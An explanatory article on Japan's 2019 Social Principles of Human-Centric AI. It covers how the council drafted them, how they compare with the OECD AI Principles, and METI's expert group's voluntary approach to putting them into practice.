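# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and METI's Work to Put Them into Practice

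## What are the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, and what do they ask for?

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are an AI policy statement that the Japanese government adopted on 29 March 2019. The document has no legal force. It contains three values, seven principles, and a request that AI developers and operators write more detailed principles of their own. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Japan's ministries, ran the process, and a council of academics, executives and lawyers wrote the text. From 2020, an expert group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) worked out how companies could act on the principles. The AI guidelines that METI now issues to business developed from that work.

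Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that have influence but are not legally binding. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Responses to the Main Comments on the Draft Report 2019* (2019) uses the term for the ministry's own AI guidelines and explains that nobody should apply them to the letter, as they would a statute.

### How the council wrote the document

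Work on the principles began on 8 May 2018 with the first meeting of a review council. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the First Session of the Review Council* (2018) list Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, as chair, and Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, as vice-chair. Kitano also led the AI task force of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. By early 2019 the council had 25 members. Some came from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and Yahoo Japan. Others included a law professor, a practising lawyer, a delegate of the Japan Medical Association and the head of a study group on technology for the elderly. The council met eight times in 2018, and *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* (Maruyama, 2023) applies quantitative text analysis to the minutes of all eight sessions.

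On 27 November 2018 the business daily Nikkei ran a front-page story that mentioned legislation and said the plan centred on a duty for companies to explain their AI. Worried enquiries followed. According to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Eighth Session of the Review Council* (2018), Sudoh opened that session, on 13 December, by telling members that neither the government nor the council's leaders had any such idea, and that the work was non-binding and aimed at best practice. The Japan Medical Association's delegate then asked whether the text would rank as a constitution, a law or just a guideline, and whether anyone could punish a breach. Sudoh answered that it was a statement of ideals without binding force, and that he hoped others would write guidelines to reflect it.

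The Cabinet Office took public comments on the draft from 15 January to 14 February 2019. Ten organisations sent 92 comments and eight individuals sent 23, according to the Cabinet Office's *Proposed Responses to the Main Comments on the Draft Principles* (2019). In the same weeks, the government renamed the council and moved it under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers chaired by the Chief Cabinet Secretary. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) record an official explaining at the 28 February session that the change was meant to make the principles the agreed position of the whole government. The ministers' council adopted the principles a month later. Japan's national action plan on business and human rights has since given all ministries the task of promoting them.

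### From values to principles

The Cabinet Office's English text, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, ranges from very broad aims to rules that others have yet to write. The broadest aim is Society 5.0, the government's name for the society it wants to follow the information society, which it counts as the fourth. In that society, AI, connected devices and robots would create new kinds of value, and a wide range of people could pursue their own well-being. One member, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka, warned that readers abroad would not recognise the term, and the final text explains it in a footnote.

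Getting there requires an AI-Ready Society, one that has changed its skills, institutions, industries and governance so that it can use AI effectively and safely. In the council's examples, people know enough about AI to use it at work and in daily life, companies assume the use of AI in their planning, and data are in a form that AI can analyse. Keidanren applied the same idea to individual firms with a five-level scale, which Kitano showed the council in February 2019. A company at level 1 barely understands AI and leaves its systems entirely to contractors, while at level 5 its data flow in real time and all its staff understand mathematics, data and AI.

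The first of the three values is dignity. People should use AI as a tool, without depending on it too much, and nobody should use it to control human behaviour in pursuit of efficiency. An earlier draft warned against depending on AI at all. Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, pointed out that some dependence was unavoidable, and the final text warns against being "overly dependent". The second value, diversity and inclusion, calls for a society where people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking can each pursue their own well-being. The third, sustainability, covers social disparities as well as climate change. The council kept "human-centric" in the title, though one member, Haruo Takeda of Hitachi, had doubts about the term on sustainability grounds. He told a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December 2018 that he would rather speak of "human-oriented" AI, because some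 people blamed the habit of putting humans at the centre for the damage to everything around them.

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI then list five areas in which society has to change: human potential, social systems, industrial structures, innovation systems and governance. At Intel's suggestion, the council added that all five matter equally. The document says people should know that bias in data can come from statistics, from social conditions or from the malice of users. It also says that health care, finance, transport and energy need a common data infrastructure so that their systems can work together, and that whoever decides on rules for AI should listen to people who have difficulty making themselves heard.

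The principles fall into two sets. The seven "Social Principles of AI" are for society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies". The "R&D and Utilization Principles" are for those who develop and operate AI. The council told developers and operators to set these principles themselves, based on the values and the seven social principles, and then to comply with them. The draft of December 2018 included six examples of what such principles might contain, but the final text has none. Kitano argued at that session that the social principles already covered nearly all of this, and that developers might do better to draw up principles that suited them. Many of the duties in the seven principles therefore belong to the state and society at large, and METI's expert group later had to sort out which ones a company could act on.

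### The seven principles

The human-centric principle opens with the firmest sentence in the document, that the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental human rights guaranteed by the Constitution and international standards. The sentence does not specify who is bound, so it applies to anyone who uses AI, including the state. The council debated the wording at length. Officials had first offered a list of rights, but Koichi Hori, an engineering professor, replaced it with a reference to the Constitution because a list might imply that any right left off it could be infringed. Kitano worried that the idea of human rights could widen while the Japanese Constitution stayed practically impossible to amend. Takehiro Ohya, the law professor, proposed two options. The council could add international norms, which would bring in privacy, a right that the Constitution does not list. Or it could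 write only "fundamental human rights", at the risk that some government would count the preservation of national unity among them. Fukuoka preferred universal wording, because a bad constitution can itself restrict rights. The council chose Ohya's first option and added international norms to the reference to the Constitution.

The same principle is vaguer on responsibility. It makes the "appropriate stakeholders" in development, delivery and use responsible for the consequences of AI "depending on the nature of the problem". The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) asked for room for human intervention in automated systems, and officials suggested a sentence that would have made this part of system design. The final English text says only that people should judge and decide for themselves how to use AI.

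The education and literacy principle is mostly work for government, but the council also called on companies and citizens to help so that the burden would not fall entirely on officials and teachers. Schools should let anyone learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, and working adults and the elderly should have the chance to retrain. Policy makers and the managers of AI businesses must understand AI accurately. When JEITA asked how accurately, the Cabinet Office left the question to a separate AI strategy, then in preparation. It handled about ten requests for detail this way.

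Every stakeholder, explicitly including government, is responsible for protecting privacy. AI that uses personal data must not infringe anyone's freedom, dignity or equality, and it should come with mechanisms that let individuals take a substantial part in managing their own data. The concern is that AI can estimate people's politics, finances and tastes from records of what they do. When the Japanese Bankers Association asked what extra care this called for, the Cabinet Office replied that data which identify nobody on their own may still reveal such things when combined.

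The most concrete demand in the security principle is that society must not depend on only one or a few types of AI. Two commenters asked why, and the Cabinet Office replied that the aim was resilience against attacks and accidents. A member of the public proposed an eighth principle on the diversity of AI and a ninth against feedback loops between connected systems, but officials thought the security principle already covered both. The principle doesn't define how much dependence is too much. It is also vague about who must act, because it refers to "society" when individual companies and agencies decide which software to buy.

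Under the principle of fair competition, even if AI resources are concentrated in one country, that country must not use its position to collect data unfairly or infringe the sovereignty of others. Dominant companies, likewise, must not use their position to collect data unfairly or compete unfairly. The words "even if" came from JEITA, which had read the draft as a ban on concentration itself. In February 2019, officials compared the text with the European Union's draft ethics guidelines and found no counterpart to the principles on competition and innovation. They suggested that Japan present these two as its own contribution.

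The principle of fairness, accountability and transparency is closest to a company's daily business. Under it, people must not suffer unjustified discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, age or religion, and whoever deploys AI should explain when it is in use, where the data came from and what makes the results sound. The fairness clause applies "under AI's design concept". The Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems, a research body, complained that this phrase put the blame for every misuse on developers. The Cabinet Office replied that it had chosen the phrase to spare developers an excessive burden, and kept it. The wording allows both readings, so the clause leaves unclear how much responsibility developers bear for discrimination.

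Under the principle of innovation, the last of the seven, the government must reform regulation in all related fields to remove barriers to AI. Universities, research institutes and companies should work together as equals and let staff move between them. The principle also calls for shared computers and networks for research, and for a platform on which people can use data from every field across national borders.

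### The software industry's objections

In February 2019, BSA, a trade association of software companies, objected to the draft's requirement for an appropriate explanation to suit each situation. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, BSA found this too prescriptive and wanted to replace it with an assessment of what level of explanation is appropriate, adding that the explanation might include the fact that AI is in use. Under that version, a company that had considered the matter and concluded that very little explanation was needed would have met the requirement.

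The final text does not resolve the objection. It keeps both the duty to explain ("Appropriate explanations should be given on a case-by-case basis") and the list of things to explain, which goes well beyond the fact that AI is in use. The draft already allowed explanations to vary from case to case. The change the Cabinet Office offered BSA was an additional phrase about reliability suited to each use.

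BSA did better with two other requests. The privacy principle now opens with a statement that not all AI raises the risks of using personal data, as BSA had asked. BSA also wanted softer wording on AI's failures in rare events and under deliberate attack, so that the text would not go out of date. Tomoyuki Higuchi, director-general of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, objected that this would weaken a necessary warning against blind trust in AI, and Kitano agreed with him. The final wording keeps the warning but limits it to "currently available technologies". BSA's fourth request was that government release its non-confidential data in machine-readable form. Officials replied that they would add this, but the English text has no such commitment.

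### Why there is no definition of AI

The council declined to define AI. In the introduction, it considers definitions by the European Commission's expert group and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, finds both ambiguous, and remarks that vagueness has even sped up research. It also reasons that AI is usually part of a larger information system, so it applies the principles to "highly complex information systems in general". Kitano had pressed for this broader scope in December 2018, saying that if the principles covered only AI, people would argue fruitlessly over which systems counted as AI.

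An earlier draft was narrower. Nakagawa recalled that it centred on systems that learn from data about their environment and change themselves accordingly, until Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks objected that this would exclude programs such as the Go player AlphaGo, which can improve by working entirely within itself. JEITA, Fujitsu, the bankers' association, the law institute and one individual all asked for something more specific than the broad wording that replaced it. Nakagawa conceded in February 2019 that the new wording covered everything, and Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan suggested borrowing from the European definition. Kitano replied that all advanced systems would soon include AI, so the two descriptions would mean the same thing.

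The Social Principles describe their scope inconsistently. One sentence applies them to complex systems that include AI technology, and the next treats AI as complex information systems in general. The two were not equivalent in 2019. In a statute, the difference would determine who had to comply. It matters less in a document without sanctions, but a company that writes its own principles still has to decide which of its systems they cover.

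### Principles that pull against each other

The council did not rank the seven principles, and they sometimes conflict, most clearly over data. The privacy principle restrains the use of personal data, while the innovation principle calls for data from all fields to move across borders. On 28 February 2019 Nakagawa warned that the government might contradict itself, because Japan's privacy law permits transfers of personal data only to countries with equivalent protection. An official answered that the draft already made privacy and security a precondition. Kitano added that the wording had to fit Japan's stance towards Europe, the United States, Britain and China, especially with the G20 talks ahead.

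The adopted text calls for data use across borders "while securing privacy and security". This makes privacy a condition of sharing but leaves open how much protection is enough. Under the privacy principle, the balance between use and protection should reflect culture and common understanding, so two countries that want to exchange data may well strike it differently. There is a smaller tension between innovation and security, because shared platforms could leave many users relying on the same few systems, which the security principle warns against.

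The choice of verbs doesn't establish a ranking either, since "must" appears in both the sentence on human rights and the one on regulatory reform. In a real conflict, human rights would presumably prevail in Japan because the Constitution binds the state, regardless of what the Social Principles contain.

### Has the text changed since 2019?

The council's conclusion asked for the principles to be revised flexibly as technology, society and the world change. The law institute wanted a timetable for revision, but the Cabinet Office refused to set one. Sudoh had told members in December 2018 that the text was for the present and the next few years. By that measure a new edition is overdue, but none seems to have appeared.

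The Cabinet Office's *Chair, Vice-Chair and Members of the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2023) shows that the council still existed on 1 April 2023, with Sudoh and Kitano in their old posts. In May of that year, a newer advisory body, the AI Strategy Council, reviewed generative AI, which produces text and images. Its *Tentative Summary of Issues on AI* names the Social Principles among earlier policies and keeps the existing strategy and philosophy in place. The OECD's *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, still listed the 2019 document as active and non-binding on 25 December 2025.

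The government has put its newer thinking into separate documents. A law on AI research and use came fully into force in September 2025 and requires the state to draw up guidelines in line with international norms. That December, the Cabinet Office's *Call for Comments on the Draft Guidelines* (2025) opened a draft to public comment for one week. The draft keeps some of the 2019 wording. It names fair competition among the things AI businesses should consider and warns against unfair data collection from a position of advantage, even where AI resources are concentrated. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association's *Opinion on the Draft Guidelines* (2025) calls this passage extremely important and asks the government to confirm that "collection" includes crawlers, programs that gather web pages without an explicit contract with the publisher.

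## How do the Social Principles relate to the OECD AI Principles?

The OECD AI Principles are the main international counterpart of Japan's Social Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members include Japan, adopted them in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They consist of five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. The two documents share most of their themes but address different people and have very different arrangements for follow-up. Only Japan's has a principle on fair competition, and only the OECD's says that people should be able to challenge an AI system's decisions about them.

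### Three texts in ten weeks

Japan's ministers adopted the Social Principles on 29 March 2019, and the OECD's ministerial council adopted its recommendation on 22 May. The G20's *AI Principles* (2019) followed on 9 June, under Japan's presidency, and G20 leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month.

The G20 text repeats the OECD's almost word for word and credits it in a footnote. But the G20 "supports" only the five principles, and "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. Education and innovation, two of Japan's seven principles, correspond to those recommendations, so they received the weaker endorsement. Neither international text has a principle on fair competition, which Japanese officials had wanted to present as a contribution of their own. Japan's G20 presidency helped spread the OECD's list of principles, while Japan's own list remained a national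 one.

### Did Japan's document shape the OECD's?

METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022) state that the Social Principles "contributed to the formulation" of the OECD recommendation, but do not explain how.

According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and an OECD committee approved the draft on 14 and 15 March. Japan adopted the Social Principles two weeks later, so any contribution to the OECD draft must have come from earlier drafts of the Social Principles or from people who worked on both texts.

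Several people were involved in both the OECD expert group and the Japanese council. The OECD's list of more than 50 experts includes two for Japan, Osamu Sudoh, who chaired the council, and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, a council member. Kentaro Kotsuki, an official of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), contributed to the OECD group and attended the council's session on 13 December 2018. By then the council had a full draft, which went out for public comment on 15 January 2019, before the OECD group's last meeting.

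At the December session, Sudoh reported on the OECD group's meeting in Paris a month earlier. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he said that the OECD's staff and member countries thought highly of Japan's work, and that a member from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called the council's efforts excellent. This praise was relayed by the council's own chair, and it doesn't show that the OECD changed any of its text because of the Japanese draft.

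The same minutes contain better evidence of the OECD's influence on the Japanese text. Sudoh told members that the OECD draft covered governance and the encouragement of industry more fully, and that the Japanese text needed additions on both. He also supported a new passage on shared computers and networks for research, partly because, he said, the OECD wanted stronger links between data. That passage is in the final version of the innovation principle.

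Japan's earlier work is stronger evidence. In April 2016, at a meeting of G7 ministers in Japan, the government handed out MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It listed eight draft principles for AI researchers, including safety, privacy, respect for human dignity and accountability. It also proposed work on an international guideline, using the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as a reference. An expert conference at MIC then produced a fuller draft with nine principles, which MIC announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). Sudoh has chaired that conference since 2016, according to his OECD profile, *Osamu Sudoh*.

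MIC intended this draft for the G7 and the OECD, according to both Tsuchiya's (2018) slides for a forum on the information society and the OECD's database entry, *AI R&D Guidelines*. Koichi Hori, who co-chaired a session at a G7 meeting in Montreal in December 2018, told the council that the Canadians and Europeans there knew the ministry's reports well.

Shared themes are weak evidence of influence, however, because so many organisations were writing similar lists. METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) cites a survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues that starts with the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group, in September 2016, followed by lists from Microsoft and Google. Japan's handout was a few months older than the first of these. Iida (2024), written by an MIC official who by then chaired the OECD's digital policy committee, puts the 2016 proposal at the start of a timeline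 leading to the OECD and G20 principles. The timeline shows only the order of events, and the OECD's account of how its principles were drafted credits the expert group and a wide consultation, without naming any national document.

METI's statement is fair if it means that Japanese experts helped write the OECD text and brought years of ministry work to the task. But there is no direct evidence that the OECD took its content from the Social Principles, so the statement is too strong if that is what it means.

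### The principles compared

The table sets each Japanese principle against the nearest OECD wording of 2019.

| Japan's principle | Nearest OECD text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Principle on human-centred values and fairness | The OECD adds the rule of law, democratic values and labour rights |
| Education and literacy | Recommendation to governments on building human capacity | The OECD adds support for workers who lose their jobs |
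| Privacy | One item in the list of human-centred values | Japan adds a role for individuals in managing their own data |
| Security | Principle on robustness, security and safety | The OECD makes those who build and run AI manage its risks; Japan leaves this to "society", and adds a warning against relying on a few types of AI |
| Fair competition | No principle; one phrase in a recommendation to governments | Japan adds unfair data collection and infringement of sovereignty |
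| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Parts of three principles: human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, and accountability | The OECD adds information that lets people challenge an outcome |
| Innovation | Recommendations to governments on research, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment and international co-operation | The OECD adds long-term public investment; Japan is firmer on regulatory reform |

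The OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, has no counterpart among Japan's seven principles. Its content appears instead in Japan's three values, chiefly diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The Cabinet Office's entry in the OECD's policy database lists the Social Principles as addressing seven of the ten OECD items, all except inclusive growth, the digital ecosystem and the policy environment. This looks like an undercount, because the Social Principles call for a shared data platform, which belongs to the digital ecosystem, and for regulatory reform, which belongs to the policy environment.

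The largest gap for people affected by AI concerns decisions that go against them. Under the OECD's 2019 transparency principle, those who build and run AI should give adversely affected people plain information on the factors and logic behind an outcome, so that they can challenge it. The nearest Japanese wording is "appropriate opportunities for an open dialogue, as required". Someone refused a loan by a bank's AI could use the OECD principle to ask for the reasons and dispute them, whereas the Japanese principle gives that person a general explanation of the system and perhaps a discussion. The council knew of stronger models, since the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka described the right to object to automated decisions in European data protection law in December 2018, though he did so to argue that the council's draft on privacy was too demanding.

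The Social Principles and the OECD AI Principles both use the word "accountability" in English, but it means different things in each. The Japanese title of the Social Principles' version uses *setsumei sekinin*, literally a responsibility to explain. Takehiro Ohya, the law professor, told the council that this was a poor translation, and Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, worried that Japanese and foreign readers would understand the principle differently. The council kept the term anyway. The OECD's principle makes those who build and run AI accountable for its proper functioning, which goes well beyond explaining it. MIC's overview of its draft 2019 report avoids the confusion by using the English word, written in Japanese script, for the OECD's principle. For its own guidelines, MIC defines accountability as naming who is responsible, explaining the decision and, where necessary, paying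 compensation.

On jobs, the OECD recommends training throughout working life, support for displaced workers and talks with employers and unions. Japan's text includes retraining but does not mention people who lose their work to AI. At the December session, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN argued that the report should look to the future and not dwell on fear of job losses. The Japan Medical Association's delegate later asked for a line on creating new jobs, and Kitano asked where people whose jobs disappear would go. Nakagawa replied that the draft's wording on more creative and productive work was meant to cover this. Japan's human-centric principle also refers to the Constitution, which guarantees workers the right to organise, so the gap on labour rights is smaller than it seems.

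Japan's text is stronger than the OECD's on privacy and competition. The OECD can be brief on privacy because it has separate standards on the subject. On competition, it recommends only that governments review their rules to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The United States would presumably have resisted a principle against the abuse of one country's dominance in AI. By Sudoh's account, it was lukewarm at the first meeting about having any recommendation.

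### Who has to act, and who follows up?

The OECD addresses companies directly by calling on all "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in the life of an AI system, to put its five principles into practice according to their roles. Governments that sign up must promote the principles and carry out the five recommendations. The Social Principles reach companies indirectly, through the principles that developers and operators are to write for themselves.

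Neither the Social Principles nor the OECD AI Principles are legally binding. However, an OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out. Japan made that commitment in May 2019 as an OECD member. The Social Principles are the Japanese government's own policy decision, and it can revise or drop them without consulting anyone abroad.

The OECD also checks progress regularly. Its digital policy committee had to report to the Council within five years, and the current text requires another report within five years of the 2024 revision and at least every ten years after that. Twice a year, the OECD invites governments to update a survey of their AI policies. By January 2024, its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's report to ministers (2024). Japan set no date for reviewing the Social Principles,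 and their entry in the same database records no evaluation.

The OECD's figures count policies that governments say they have introduced, so they are weak evidence of whether companies follow the principles. The report concludes that countries are implementing the recommendation, but a national AI strategy can match the OECD's themes without changing how anyone builds AI.

### What did the 2024 update change?

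The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles themselves in May 2024. Much of the revision responds to generative AI. Those who build and run AI should now address false information that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression, and guard against misuse and unintended use. If a system risks causing undue harm, people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely. The accountability principle now covers risk management and the tracing of data and decisions, and it extends to suppliers and to intellectual property. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, support the updated principles.

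The update mostly made the OECD Principles less like Japan's text, which has not changed since 2019. The Social Principles have no counterpart to the OECD passages on false information, suppliers or safe shutdown. JEITA's request for room for human intervention would have come close to the passage on safe shutdown.

The OECD principles have moved closer to Japan's in a few places. The OECD now mentions environmental sustainability explicitly, and Japan's sustainability value already covered climate change. The OECD also asks for information on where a system's data came from, which was part of Japan's transparency principle from the start. It now recommends that governments adopt "outcome-based approaches" and promote an agile policy environment. This is close to the flexible, goal-based regulation that METI had been promoting since 2020, although the OECD does not credit Japan with the idea.

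### How METI used both texts

The differences between the two lists mattered less to METI's expert group than governments' broad agreement on the principles. In its 2021 report, the group treats AI principles as the goals of governance and argues that the discussion was moving from what the principles should be to how to carry them out. The report's diagram of sample principles draws on both lists, including fair competition and education from Japan's and robustness and inclusiveness from the OECD's.

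The Governance Guidelines list the seven Japanese principles as their starting point but take their definition of an AI system from the OECD. METI needed a definition so that companies would know which of their systems the guidelines covered. In November 2018 the OECD's experts had been no closer to a definition than the Japanese council. Sudoh recalled that the staff had shown a long list of candidate definitions and that the meeting saw no prospect of agreement. A subgroup on the question "What is AI?" kept working, and the OECD published the group's common understanding of an AI system with its report.

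METI's guidelines adapt the OECD's wording to define an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", with varying degrees of autonomy. The system may be a machine as well as software. METI then limited this definition to systems built with machine learning, where a program derives its rules at least partly from data. This is much narrower than the Social Principles' "highly complex information systems in general". However, the guidelines suggest that companies also consult them for other software that could replace human decisions in ways users cannot easily see. A footnote repeats the council's view that AI has no clear definition.

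In 2023 the OECD revised the definition of an AI system that Japan had borrowed. It dropped the requirement that humans define a system's objectives and added "content" to the list of outputs, so that the definition clearly covered generative AI. The joint MIC and METI guidelines for business define an AI system in their own words, as a system containing software that can operate with varying autonomy and learn while in use. Slides by Ogura of MIC show this definition next to the OECD's 2024 definition.

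## How did METI's expert group plan to put the principles into practice?

In two 2021 reports, METI's expert group proposed a voluntary guideline to help companies turn the Social Principles into internal procedures. The group saw no need for a general AI law and limited binding rules to fields such as cars and medicine, which already had them. The government has mostly kept to this plan since, even in the AI law of 2025, but in 2026 it announced a continuing review that covers both that law and the Social Principles.

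### The group and its two reports

Two government-wide plans, the AI Strategy 2019 and the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2020, called for ministries to discuss how Japan should govern AI in line with the principles. The ministries could consider regulation, standards, guidelines and audits, but the result had to be "conducive to the competitiveness of Japanese industry and increased social acceptance".

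In 2020, METI set up the Expert Group on Architecture for AI Principles to be Practiced, chaired by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo. METI's interim report of 15 January 2021, *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0*, lists 14 members. They included people from NTT Data, Panasonic and Microsoft Japan, law professors, practising lawyers, an insurer and an auditor, but nobody from a consumer organisation. After a round of public comments, METI renamed the body the Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented and enlarged it to 19 members, including the heads of two consumer organisations. The enlarged group issued Ver. 1.1 on 9 July 2021. Only the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka sat on both METI's group and the council that wrote the Social Principles.

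The group defined AI governance as the design and operation of technical, organisational and social systems that make the most of AI's benefits while keeping its risks at a level stakeholders accept. By this definition, a company doesn't have to remove every risk it can foresee.

### From shared goals to a voluntary guideline

The group took its approach from another METI panel, the Study Group on a New Governance Model in Society 5.0, which published a report called *Governance Innovation* in July 2020. That panel argued that lawmaking is too slow for digital technology, so the law misses new risks while detailed rules written for older technology stop companies from trying new things. It recommended goal-based governance, in which rules set a result and companies choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule could forbid unfair refusals of credit and let each bank show how it prevents them,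 instead of prescribing one test for every credit-scoring system.

The panel gave companies a large role because they hold most of the relevant information. Companies would design their own controls, explain them to the public and accept checks ranging from self-assessment to an outside audit, depending on the risk. A second report, in draft by February 2021, proposed agile governance, which repeats a cycle of analysing risks, setting goals, designing systems, operating, evaluating and revising. The government would review its own guidelines in the same way.

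According to the expert group, the Social Principles set the goals, but companies lacked a way to turn them into working rules. Members of an industry association had tried to write AI principles into their in-house rules and concluded that they needed more practical guidance to connect the two. The expert group therefore proposed a non-binding "intermediate" guideline, to be drafted with a wide range of people.

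The association's experience is good evidence that companies needed more detail, but it doesn't show that the detail should be voluntary, since binding rules would also have provided it. The case for a voluntary guideline depends on the separate claim that binding rules would hold back innovation. The group relied mainly on the opinions of industry to support that claim.

The *Governance Innovation* model was also stricter than the expert group's version. It called for laws to set the goals, whereas the group took its goals from a non-binding document. The model also called for penalties strong enough to make companies comply, with allowance for those that had done their best against an uncertain risk.

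METI's group chose to arrange the guideline much like Singapore's framework, which was built around the tasks of running a company, such as internal oversight and communication with customers. The European Commission's expert group and MIC had each explained what their principles required, one at a time, but METI's group thought companies would struggle to turn comments on separate principles into management practice. Its outline begins with preparing the company, then covers developing or introducing a system, and ends with operating it.

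### The four layers

The group sorted all the rules it found, in Japan and abroad, into four layers.

| Layer | What belongs there | Examples from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Values to protect, whatever the technology | The Social Principles and the OECD AI Principles |
| Horizontal intermediate rules | Rules for AI in every sector: guidelines, binding regulation and international standards | Singapore's framework; the European Commission's proposed regulation |
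| Rules for specific targets | Rules for one use, one sector or government itself | Illinois's law on AI in video job interviews; Japan's traffic law on self-driving cars |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Ways to check conduct and respond to failures | Inspection of documents by authorities; audits; investigation of incidents |

Several layers can apply to the same system. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals would take its goals from the Social Principles and its internal procedures from the intermediate guideline. The hospital would still be subject to Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act, which allows only doctors to practise medicine, so a doctor remains responsible for the final diagnosis.

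By 2021, governments broadly shared the goals, and many already had rules for particular sectors. They disagreed about the scheme's second layer, where a government could choose guidelines or binding regulation.

### Which principles did the group leave to the state?

In two footnotes, the group reduced the number of principles that companies had to handle. In one, it suggested a reading in which companies' own principles need not cover all seven social principles, and fair competition and innovation are mainly matters for legislators and ministries. In the other, it explained that existing law already deals with unfair competition, and that the group's own work mainly concerned governance to make up for AI's poor explainability (the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a given result).

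The 2019 text offers some support for this reading. The Cabinet Office addressed the seven principles to society and above all to the state, and only government can carry out the regulatory reform that the innovation principle calls for. Japan also has a competition law and an agency to enforce it.

But the same reasoning would excuse companies from nearly everything, because all seven principles are addressed to society. The group did not single out the education principle, even though education is more obviously the government's job than fair competition is. The 2019 text also doesn't exempt developers and operators from any of the seven when they write their own principles. The fair competition principle is partly about what dominant companies do with data, and the innovation principle includes methods for confirming the quality of AI, which is work for the companies that build it. The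 group's reading is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but the text gives it little support.

The focus on explainability also had a drawback, because a company can explain a system fully and still use it to discriminate or to collect data unfairly.

### Objections from companies and consumers

Companies worried that a voluntary checklist would become mandatory in practice. Customers and officials might expect them to meet every item, and a company new to AI might not realise that it could skip items that didn't apply. The group agreed, and decided that the guideline should help companies build processes and organisations, avoid setting a single standard for everyone, and include examples for beginners. It also wanted the guideline to serve as a benchmark of trustworthiness in dealings between companies. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that nobody would have to follow it,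 because a supplier has little choice if its largest customer asks for compliance.

Companies that sell AI to other businesses had another complaint. They can meet a customer's specifications, and the customer may still misuse the product. The European expert group's checklist includes a question about whether a system might harm society or democracy, and some of the people METI's group heard from considered it inappropriate for a supplier that doesn't control the final use. The problem is common in Japan, where the data, the model and the service often come from different companies. Customers also sometimes asked developers to guarantee a system's quality in numbers, which is hard to do when nobody can fully see how the system works. The group wanted companies along the supply chain to agree on what makes a system trustworthy, including good management and dialogue as well as measured performance.

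Keidanren and JEITA were concerned about trade secrets, and both had told the European Commission that authorities should not demand algorithms without good reason. METI's group preferred to encourage companies to explain their systems voluntarily. Voluntary explanation protects secrets, but it also lets companies choose what outsiders learn.

Surveys suggested that many consumers knew little about AI. In one by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, 21% of respondents had not heard of AI or did not understand what it was used for, and 43% felt that consumers received too little information. In a 2017 survey by Fujitsu Research Institute, the most common answer was that respondents had no specific image of robots and AI yet. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency published a handbook on using AI in July 2020. The group accepted that informing consumers was not enough, because a handbook is of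 little use if companies don't disclose how they use AI. It gave this as a further reason for the guideline, although a voluntary guideline doesn't entitle consumers to that information.

The report's position on surveillance softened in 2021, even though two consumer representatives joined the group that year. In January the group wrote that citywide cameras monitoring the public might need restrictions to protect privacy, even when used to prevent crime. The July version suggests only that operational guidelines might be necessary, and adds that these should not hinder the social benefits of new technology. The group gave no reason for the change.

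### Why did the group reject a general AI law?

Both reports conclude, in the same words, that binding horizontal requirements for AI systems were "unnecessary at the moment", citing the opinions of industry and the effort to improve consumers' knowledge through the handbook.

On 21 April 2021, between the two reports, the European Commission proposed the opposite approach in a draft regulation that sorted AI systems into four groups by risk. It treated some systems as unacceptable. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements including risk management, suitable training data and robustness, and their providers would have to assess them before sale, monitor them afterwards and report serious incidents. Some other systems would have transparency duties, and the rest could rely on voluntary measures. Authorities could impose penalties.

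The group objected to little of the content. It noted that several of the European requirements matched good practice that Japanese bodies already recommended, such as checking that test data cover the cases a system will meet. Japanese companies, however, could ignore the recommendations. The group also pointed out that 14 European countries, including France, Denmark and Sweden, had called for soft law in October 2020.

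The evidence from industry was more mixed than the conclusion suggests. It came largely from public comments on an earlier Commission paper that set out several options. Nobody in industry favoured binding rules for all AI, but many accepted them in theory for high-risk uses if the scope was narrow. Comments on rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, were generally favourable. The comments are a good argument against a law covering all AI, but a much weaker one against a law limited to high-risk uses. BEUC had criticised the Commission's earlier plan for regulating too little.

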